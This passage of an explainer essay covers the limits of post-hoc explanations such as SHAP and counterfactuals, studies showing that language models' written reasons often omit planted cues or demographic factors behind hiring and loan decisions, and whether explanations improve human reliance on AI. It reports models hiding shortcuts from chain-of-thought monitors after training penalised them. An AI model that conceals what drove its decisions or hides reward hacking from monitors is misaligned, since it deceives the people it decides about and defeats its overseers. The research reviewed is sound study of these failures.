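For a straight-line model the gradient is as informative as possible, because the applicant's score and the slope together pin down the whole line. The results for larger families of functions are much worse:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
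| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose slope is limited and changes slowly |
| SHAP, marginal method | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |

The proof is easiest to picture for gradients. Suppose the lender discloses that at an income of 45,000 the score rises by 2 points per thousand. For any other incomes, and any coin-toss labels for them, there is a smooth curve that matches the labels and passes through the applicant's score. Bending that curve slightly around 45,000, in a gap too narrow to contain any of the other incomes, can make its slope there exactly 2 points per thousand. The bent curve agrees with the lender's explanation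 and still matches every label. The functions that fit the explanation can therefore fit random labels as well as before, and the applicant has learned nothing about how the lender treats an income of 46,000.

SHAP can also fail, though this is less obvious because it draws on outputs from across the data. Apart from the model's average output, the calculation uses only cases that share at least one exact input value with the applicant. When inputs vary continuously, almost nobody does, and a deep enough tree can give everybody else almost any output without changing the applicant's SHAP values.

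### Restoring the missing information

By the same reasoning, restricting the model can repair an explanation. If the lender guarantees that the slope changes only slowly, a slope of 2 at 45,000 limits how the model can behave at 46,000. Limiting a tree's depth helps because it caps the number of leaves, and the leaves used to match the explanation can't be used elsewhere.

A lender can also keep a complicated model and make the explanation cover a region instead of a single point. "Nobody with an income below 50,000 passes" is informative about trees of any depth, because it gives the decision for everyone in that group. A counterfactual becomes informative if the lender guarantees that no smaller change would reverse the decision. The search methods used in practice return a nearby case with a different outcome, without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

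Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) turn these repairs into a document for the person who receives the explanation in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. One example card is for a decision tree trained on German credit data. According to the card, a refused applicant should open a savings account and put in 100 marks. Any larger amount would also work, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. The card also lists a change of job and a new dependant as things that might alter the decision. Without the card, an applicant could easily save the money, open a checking account for their salary and be refused again.

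In their second example, a doctor uses SHAP to check a model that predicts heart disease. Among one patient's 50 closest neighbours in the data, the SHAP values for age rose with age, so the doctor would naturally conclude that the model gives older patients a higher risk. But when the researchers raised only this patient's age, the predicted risk fell. This can happen because the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, can also depend on age, and a plot for age alone doesn't show them. The card adds upper and lower limits for the real change in the prediction. If the limits are far apart, the doctor knows not to draw that conclusion from the plot.

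In an additive model, each SHAP value depends only on its own input. The 2026 paper proves an approximate converse for small regions. Suppose that within a region, the variance in each SHAP value that its own input doesn't explain is at most ε. Then some additive model matches the black box there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of inputs. With 10 inputs and an ε of 0.0001, that limit is 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1. That would be a large error for a predicted probability, so the guarantee is useful only when the unexplained variance is very small.

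### Which way should the applicant move?

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attribution can show which way an applicant's score would move if their income rose a little.

Their theorem covers methods with two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average over the reference cases, and in a model without interactions each input's attribution must depend on that input alone. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. Let p be the chance of answering correctly for the least favourable model whose score goes up, and q the same chance for the least favourable model whose score goes down. Anyone who relies only on the attributions is limited to

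p + q ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves p + q = 1.

A model with income as its only input shows why. Suppose an applicant earning 45,000 scores 560 and the reference applicant, earning 50,000, scores 620. The attribution to income must be −60, however the model scores the incomes in between. At one lender, the score rises steadily from 560 to 620. At another, it drops to 550 at an income of 46,000 and then rises to 620. Earning 1,000 more would raise the applicant's score at the first lender but lower it at the second, even though both would report −60. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs of models exist for every attribution value, provided the family of models can include simple functions made of straight segments, as neural networks can.

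These are worst cases, so the paper also examines averages. It shows that for a simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a normal distribution, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time for a suitable set of reference cases.

They then trained ordinary neural networks on three image datasets and five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starts and picked 20 test cases. They moved one input up and down by as much as 10% of its range to see how the output changed, and checked whether the attributions predicted this. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because those networks were fairly simple. On the images, every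 method was close to guessing.

Part of SHAP's failure comes from people using its attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. The −20 for income is correct as a comparison with somebody on 50,000, but it doesn't predict the effect of a pay rise. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the trial's survival results. It makes little difference to patients excluded from a trial whether the values were wrong or the researchers misread them.

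Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a plainer method, which is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of input, and a user wants to know whether moving one input by up to δ can shift the output by ε or more. If the user tries n random values, the chance of detecting such an effect is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

with no false alarms. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The cost grows quickly when inputs act together, and for ten inputs the researchers estimate that a similar chance takes roughly 20,000 runs. An attribution is cheaper than that for many models, but it answers a different question.

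### Do the theorems describe the models people use?

Both impossibility results allow for functions that no lender would deliberately choose. Training on real data tends to produce better-behaved models, and Günther and colleagues note that researchers have built accurate image classifiers whose gradients change slowly. Their definition classifies an explanation only as informative or not, so an explanation could count as informative while giving the reader almost no information. They don't yet have a measure of how much information a useful explanation would need.

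The 2026 paper replies that an applicant can't assume the model is well behaved. That seems right, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the title *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* might suggest. An explanation of an unknown model isn't guaranteed to be accurate, but it may be, and a lender that has checked its own model may have good reason to believe that it is. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues are better evidence that explanations can fail in practice, because they used normally trained networks. Those networks were small, though, and the results provide little evidence about the boosted trees that many organisations use for tabular data. All of this also assumes an honest operator, but an operator with something to hide can produce explanations that look harmless.

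SHAP recovers additive models exactly, but this guarantee gives defenders of post-hoc methods limited support because people can already read those models. Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if the curve for each input can jump without limit. SHAP would correctly report that an income of 45,000 adds 10 points, but the reader still wouldn't know what 46,000 adds, whereas someone with an EBM can look at the whole curve.

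Afroogh and colleagues share Rudin's broader objection that any explanation simpler than the model must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This goes too far, because an explanation can be partial without being false, as long as the reader knows what it covers. For example, "Nobody with an income below 50,000 passes" leaves out most of the credit formula but is true without exception.

For some tasks even a partial explanation of that kind is impossible. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) examines explanations that pick out a part of the input that is enough to determine the label, whatever else the input contains. For example, the film review "good film" is positive, and "not a good film" is negative. No selection of words from the first can guarantee a positive label, because the second contains all of them. The paper proves that explanations of this kind exist for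 a task exactly when it has no such conflicts. In ENZYMES, a dataset of protein structures, only 2.2% of the cases cause conflicts, but removing the conflicts would mean changing the labels of 82% of the cases.

An explanation of uncertain faithfulness can still be useful to someone who means to check it, as Breiman did when he built a regression on the one hepatitis input that his forest had pointed to. If the forest had misled him, the regression would have predicted badly and he would have lost little time. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) states that scientists who use explanations this way need the explanation to match the model and the model to match the world. In the heart-attack study, a perfectly faithful explanation of the full model could have listed chest scans, one of the two leaking inputs, as a strong predictor,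 but this would not have helped identify who is at risk.

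## Do a language model's stated reasons explain its decisions?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can screen job or loan applications and write reasons for each decision. These reasons are weaker evidence about the model than LIME or SHAP explanations, so they don't make those methods unnecessary. SHAP calculates its numbers by running the model on altered inputs, so the numbers depend on what the model does. A language model's reasons are just more text that it generates. If it rejects an applicant and then writes "because of the missed payment", it might have written the same sentence after a decision that was based on the applicant's name.

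### Reasoning before the answer, justification after it

A justification written after a decision cannot have influenced it. The language model has already written the decision and continues with words that fit it. A chain of thought, which is reasoning written before the answer, can influence the answer because the model bases each new word on all the text so far. Developers now train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought and then a separate answer for the user.

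A language model's answer may not depend on the reasoning it writes out. One test is to cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that when Lanham and colleagues did this to Claude models in 2023, the answers depended on the reasoning much more for some tasks than for others.

### Planting a cue

Another test is to add an irrelevant cue to the question. If the model changes its answer to match the cue, the cue probably caused the change, and researchers can check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They suggested an answer in the question, for example by attributing it to an expert, and found that models shifted towards that answer but never mentioned the suggestion in their reasoning.

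There was some hope that reasoning models would explain their decisions more faithfully, since they write longer chains of thought, which help them solve harder problems. Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two of these models with six kinds of cue. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought isn't evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

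Young repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The models switched to the planted wrong answer in 10,276 cases with a written cue. Young measured how often the models acknowledged the cue in two ways. In the first, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. In the second, any telltale keyword counted as an acknowledgement, and only the remaining cases went to a panel of three other models.

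| Planted cue | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key hidden in the question's formatting | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automated grader expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
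| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The single judge's figures ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with little relation to the models' size.

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but the two aren't comparable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to blunter cues, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The definition alone can change the conclusion, since with the professor cue the reasoning almost always mentioned the professor, but the single judge found that it relied on the professor's opinion in only about half the cases. Young did not check either measure against human labels.

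Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. Moving the planted answer to the top of the list, with no written cue, produced 186 switches. If 186 of the 650 switches under the "you chose this before" cue also happened by chance, with no acknowledgement of the cue, the acknowledgement rate for the rest would still be only about 50%, up from 35.5%.

### What the user gets to read

A refused applicant would normally receive only the model's answer, which contains much less than its chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) classified 10,506 cases in which a cue had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the cue but the answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%. In Young's comparison, the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the cue in 93% of cases and its answers never did. Young had asked the models only to select an option, so short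 answers may account for part of this gap. A lender who asked for a refusal letter would get more text, but nothing in these results suggests that the letter would mention the cue.

Asking a model directly what influenced its answer isn't reliable either. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although their answers showed that they had used it.

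### Hiring and lending

The results on cues might not carry over to real decisions such as hiring, because job applications don't contain planted answer keys. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested hiring with real résumés, changing only details that signal race or gender, such as the name. They also instructed the models not to discriminate. The instruction worked in a simple set-up, but when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

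Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the reasons three commercial models gave for their decisions. Karvonen and Marks then examined the chains of thought of a reasoning model, Claude 4 Sonnet, for the 63 résumés on which changing the candidate's apparent race or gender had reversed the decision. None of these chains of thought mentioned race or gender.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of search in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model reads a few applications and proposes factors that might matter, then writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor. A factor counts as unstated if it has a statistically significant effect on the tested model's decisions but the tested model cites it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, lending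 and university admissions.

In 2,500 artificial loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation, the model refused one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The refused applicant would have received a reason that was true of their file, but could not have known that the model accepted the same ratio in the other application.

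Some of the unstated factors were not demographic. Gemma 3 27B approved applicants who seemed proficient in English 4.8 points more often, and formally written applications 4.4 points more often. Arcuschin and colleagues call all the unstated factors "biases" in a neutral sense, since some might be defensible grounds for a decision. If a lender leaves a factor out of its letter, the applicant can't dispute it, whether or not it is defensible.

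The search could also miss factors, because it tests only those that the first model proposes. To check for this, the researchers gave a model 40 secret biases through its instructions, and the search found 34 of them.

Other researchers have compared a model's stated reasons with its SHAP values. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats the reasons as unverified claims to audit in this way. That is sensible, but SHAP has its own faults, and a mismatch doesn't show whether the stated reasons or the SHAP values are wrong. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) makes the same comparison for loans and bankruptcies. In its results, three small language models predicted loan repayment with AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.67. Fluent reasons deserve suspicion because a language model can explain a poor prediction as confidently as a good one.

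### Medicine

Medical studies suggest the same, though most are small. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) changed individual facts in exam questions about patients and compared each fact's effect on the answer with how often the explanation mentioned it. In one question, the patient's mental status on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other fact, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, adding a line that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option 74 to 85% of the time, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, while those of the other two almost never did. Yet Claude followed the hint more often than ChatGPT did. A subtler cue, in which the right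 answer to every worked example was option B, had almost no effect on any of the models.

Afolabi and colleagues also asked each model to quote the part of the question behind each step of its reasoning. They then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, which the researchers took as a sign that most of the stated steps were rationalisations.

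That conclusion is too strong, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question in the study describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. A doctor who relied on all three might well give the same diagnosis without the silver hair. The researchers call the 10% a lower bound because they never removed two steps together. They also report that the removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. But ChatGPT's correction rate is based on only the eight questions out of 100 that it got wrong, and all three models were slightly less accurate overall after the removals.

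### When training reaches the reasoning

Developers can unintentionally make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google reported an example in October 2026 in the safety documents for its model Gemini 4 Argon, which include a post by Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), and the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, and developers penalise this. Google accidentally applied this penalty to the written reasoning as well.

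To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while language about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. Anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would have thought its behaviour was improving when it was getting worse.

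Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that accidents at Anthropic, similar to Google's, have made it harder to judge how Anthropic's current models behave. Later models could partly inherit the problem if they learn from the reasoning of earlier ones. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's risk report did not depend much on reading the models' reasoning, so preserving that reasoning had not been a priority.

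The same thing could happen at a lender whose compliance department penalises a model whenever its reasons mention an applicant's postcode. The model might stop using postcodes, or it might only stop mentioning them, and its stated reasons would look the same either way.

### When written reasoning is informative

Written reasoning can still be useful when it is incomplete. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o monitored a stronger model, o3-mini, on programming tasks by reading its chains of thought. The paper reports that this could be far more effective at catching shortcuts than looking only at o3-mini's actions and outputs. This kind of monitoring works if the reasoning mentions misbehaviour often enough, even if it doesn't fully account for the decision.

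A model's stated reasoning is most informative when the model can't do the task without it. If a model can multiply two long numbers only by writing out the intermediate steps, those steps are part of the calculation, and an error in one will usually make the answer wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that this supports monitoring on complex tasks, but point out that even necessary reasoning may not include everything that affected the answer.

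Karvonen and Marks suspect that screening résumés is a different kind of task, because a model can easily produce a plausible reason for either decision. Simple loan decisions are probably similar. If so, written reasoning is least reliable for many of the decisions people most want explained. The problem may also affect harder tasks as models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 get better at solving them without writing out the steps.

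Tests with planted cues can also make reasoning look less faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the cue. If a prompt includes a professor's suggested answer, for example, a model might check it with a real calculation and write down only the calculation, leaving an account that is incomplete but not false. Models also state many influences openly. In the hiring test, Arcuschin and colleagues found that where a candidate lived and whether they had worked abroad affected decisions, and the models' stated reasons mentioned both.

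### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an application, rather than the text it writes. Karvonen and Marks did this with four models whose parameters are public. They ran each model on short artificial scenarios and averaged its activations separately for Black and White people. The difference between the two averages gave a direction that represents race inside the model. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

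They then removed the differences along each direction. If v is the list of activations, u the direction (scaled to length 1) and b the midpoint between the two groups, the edited activations are

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose Black candidates average 3 along the direction and White candidates average −1. The edit sets every candidate's value to the midpoint, 1, so the later calculations can't use that difference.

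The edit reduced gaps in interview rates from as much as 11 percentage points to below 2.5 in every test, and usually below 1. It lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. It also shrank the gap when the only clue to race was membership of a university's alumni network, although Karvonen and Marks had found the direction using other material. This is good evidence that the models inferred race from the university and used it in their decisions, which was not apparent from their written reasons.

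With this method, the researchers had to decide in advance to look for race and gender, so they would miss any influence that nobody suspected. The result also describes a pattern across many candidates and doesn't explain why a particular one was refused. In medicine, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no study comparing a model's internal reasoning with what it wrote.

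A lender that rents a commercial model usually can't see the model's activations. But it can still test the model as Arcuschin and colleagues did, by changing one sentence in an application, running the model again and seeing whether the decision changes.

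## Do explanations make people rely on AI only when it is right?

In experiments, explanations tend to make people follow an AI's advice more often, including when the advice is wrong. Their final decisions are usually no better than when they see the advice alone. There are exceptions, and a few changes to how people receive advice seem to reduce overreliance.

The people in these experiments use an AI's advice to make a decision themselves, as a doctor or loan officer would. Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help them, because it can accurately describe how the model reached a wrong answer. The explanation then helps only if they notice the flaw in the model's reasoning.

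### Trust, reliance and correct decisions

Researchers measure at least four different outcomes, and they often treat one as evidence of another. Stated trust is how much confidence people report in the system, usually on a questionnaire. Reliance is how often they follow its advice. Appropriate reliance is following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Decision accuracy is how often their final answer is correct.

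Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications with help from an AI that is right about 80 of them. The officer can only approve or reject each one, so overriding the AI is correct exactly when the AI is wrong. The table uses invented numbers to compare the officer's results with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
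| Right advice followed | 68 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| All advice followed | 76 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 68 + 12 = 80 | 72 + 6 = 78 |

Explanations lead the officer to trust the AI more and follow it more often. The officer accepts four more pieces of correct advice but also six more pieces of wrong advice, and so makes two more mistakes overall. A researcher who measured only trust or reliance would miss the extra mistakes and conclude that the explanations helped.

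In this example, appropriate reliance and accuracy are equivalent because there are only two possible decisions. A doctor choosing among four diagnoses, however, may rightly reject the AI's incorrect suggestion and then pick another incorrect one.

How much people say they trust an AI is also an imperfect guide to how often they follow it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. People reported relying on the AI more if they used its explanations to decide, and less if they used the underlying evidence, perhaps because people who are wary of a system look at the evidence.

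### The effect on stated trust

Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and users' trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). The abstract describes this as moderate, but the paper's own scale classes anything below 0.3 as weak. A correlation of this size means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

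The studies' results also varied much more than chance would produce. Atf and Lewis estimate the variance between studies at 0.009, which implies that the true correlation in most settings lies between 0.01 and 0.38. In some settings, explainability has almost nothing to do with trust. The correlation also can't show whether explainability causes trust or trust causes people to see a system as explainable, because people who already trust a system may rate it as easier to understand.

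Clinicians are similarly lukewarm about explanations. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, participants rated whether explanations had increased their trust in a model's predictions, on a five-point scale with zero as neutral. The average was 0.54 for feature attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Feature attributions scored highest, although they are easy to misread.

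Reviews report mixed results. According to *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues found that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations can raise clinicians' trust, while confusing or demanding ones can leave it unchanged or lower it. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covers 20 papers on explainability, which averaged 285 participants each. Some found that explanations increased trust and reliance, particularly when heatmaps helped people with complex visual tasks. Others found that explanations increased mental effort, slowed people down or had no effect on trust.

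More trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and colleagues, who point out that an interpretable model may also give people reason to distrust it. If a hospital's model is bad, an explanation that lowers doctors' trust in it is useful.

### People and AI working together

The largest body of evidence about decisions comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cited. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

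To combine results from different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23). An organisation that cared only about the performance measured in these experiments would therefore, on average, have done better to leave the decision to the better of the two.

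Vaccaro and colleagues also tested whether explanations changed the results. Their supplementary data give these averages, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Performance of people with AI | AI with explanations | AI without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

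The differences are tiny and slightly favour leaving explanations out, though neither is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might give this line of research less emphasis, but that may be too hasty. The intervals are wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction, and the comparison is partly between different experiments, with different tasks and participants. The results also varied greatly, so explanations could have helped in some experiments and done harm in others, even though the average difference is near zero.

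The results did depend on who was better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, with a g of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was 73% accurate at two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

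### How persuasion can look like better judgement

An explanation can raise people's accuracy without helping them tell right advice from wrong. Suppose a loan officer and an AI each decide 80 of 100 applications correctly, and both are right about 70 of them. Each is then right about 10 that the other gets wrong. If explanations persuade the officer to follow the AI in one in five of these disagreements, chosen at random, the officer gains two correct decisions and loses two, on average. If the AI were more accurate than the officer, following it at random in the same way would raise the officer's accuracy on average.

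Now suppose the AI is right about 90 applications, and both the AI and the officer are right about 75. Only the AI is right about 15, and only the officer is right about 5. If the officer gives way in one in five disagreements, they now gain three correct decisions and lose one. Their accuracy improves, but only because they give way more often to an AI that is more accurate than they are.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) examined studies in which explanations had improved people's accuracy and found that the AI alone would have done better. In one study of detecting deceptive reviews, people alone were 51% accurate, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%. The paper argued that this made much of the earlier evidence for explanations unconvincing.

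In one experiment, the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Researchers recruited 1,626 people online and assigned about 100 to each version of three tasks. In two tasks, participants decided whether a review of a beer or a book was positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. In the third, they answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, which was either a set of words highlighted by LIME or an expert in the review tasks, or a short argument by an expert in the law-school task.

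The AI helped people in all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate with the recommendation and confidence score, which was more accurate than the AI alone. When LIME's highlights were added, they were 88% accurate, and no explanation made people significantly more accurate than the confidence score did in any task. Explanations of the AI's chosen answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right, but lowered it on the beer reviews and law-school questions when the AI was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, as expected when a person and an AI are equally accurate.

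Participants often overestimated how much the AI had helped them. Bansal and colleagues also tried adaptive explanations, which added the case for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. When experts wrote these explanations, 70% of people judging beer reviews said the AI had helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. On the law-school questions, the shares were 63% and 45%. Accuracy did not rise significantly in either task.

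Language models can now explain a prediction in fluent prose instead of highlighting a few words, but this hasn't stopped people from relying on AI when it is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw only the AI's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. Adding explanations from a language model raised reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and sometimes more, and did not meaningfully improve average accuracy.

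*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. But people correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the gain in appropriate reliance as evidence that explanations help people distinguish right advice from wrong.

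Some large experiments find that people perform better with explanations. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, asked 4,302 people without medical training to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Participants received no AI help, a prediction, or a prediction with an explanation, and the explanations improved their performance. The improvement may be useful to patients trying to understand a report, whatever its cause, but a higher overall score doesn't show whether people judged the advice better or followed a good AI more often.

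### Interval counterfactuals

The type of explanation may also affect reliance. In the study by Röber and colleagues, 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. Each person received feature attributions, a counterfactual with one set of altered values, a counterfactual with a range for each value, or no explanation. In the last part, they chose for each house whether to make the prediction themselves or leave it to the AI.

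People who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanation, but point counterfactuals and attributions had no significant effect. In an earlier part of the experiment, where everyone could see the AI's prediction, the interval group's price estimates were also significantly closer to the true prices. The researchers conclude that intervals are clearly superior.

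Their figures on price estimates don't support such a strong conclusion. In their statistical model, intervals reduced error by 0.164, which was statistically significant, and point counterfactuals reduced it by 0.123, which narrowly missed significance. The two reductions did not differ significantly from each other. The interval group was also no better than the others at guessing what the AI would predict for a new house. When the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house, explanations made no difference to reliance, and every group chose the AI more than half the time.

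Relying on the AI was probably sensible here, because participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgement. But the experiment did not test whether intervals would help people recognise which houses the AI was badly wrong about.

### Readable models and missed mistakes

An interpretable model avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether such models help users in four experiments with 3,800 people, published as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. All versions gave the same prediction for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

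In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw ten ordinary apartments, then two with more bathrooms than bedrooms. People who could see the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-input black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

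The odd apartments exposed a flaw in the model. It added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula had the information needed to spot this, yet they corrected the overpricing less than people who couldn't see it. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

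Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Participants had also just guessed what the model would predict, and this may have influenced them. Those who could see the formula guessed accurately, which left them with a high figure in mind.

In a third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced every apartment before they knew anything about the model. Those who later saw the formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who did not. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who saw no warning, those shown the formula once again corrected the model less, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who saw the warning.

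The visible formula was still useful to the researchers, who used it to work out which apartments would fool the model. They were looking for a weakness, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another. A loan officer with a queue of applications is closer to the participants' position, and may find a short warning that a case is unusual more useful than a complete account of the model.

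### Explanations that are cheap to check

Explanations can reduce overreliance when checking them takes less effort than doing the task. If an AI tells you that 8,051 is not a prime number, you might take its word for it, since finding the factors by hand is tedious. If it adds "because 83 × 97 = 8,051", you can check the multiplication in under a minute and catch any mistake. Highlighting words in a review doesn't save effort in the same way, because you have to read the whole review to tell whether the words represent it, and by then you no longer need the AI.

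Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) developed this idea with a cost-benefit framework. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* cites their work as evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance in some scenarios, against other research in which people accepted explained advice whether or not it was correct. On this view, people who accept wrong advice are often making a reasonable decision about effort. Checking is worthwhile if

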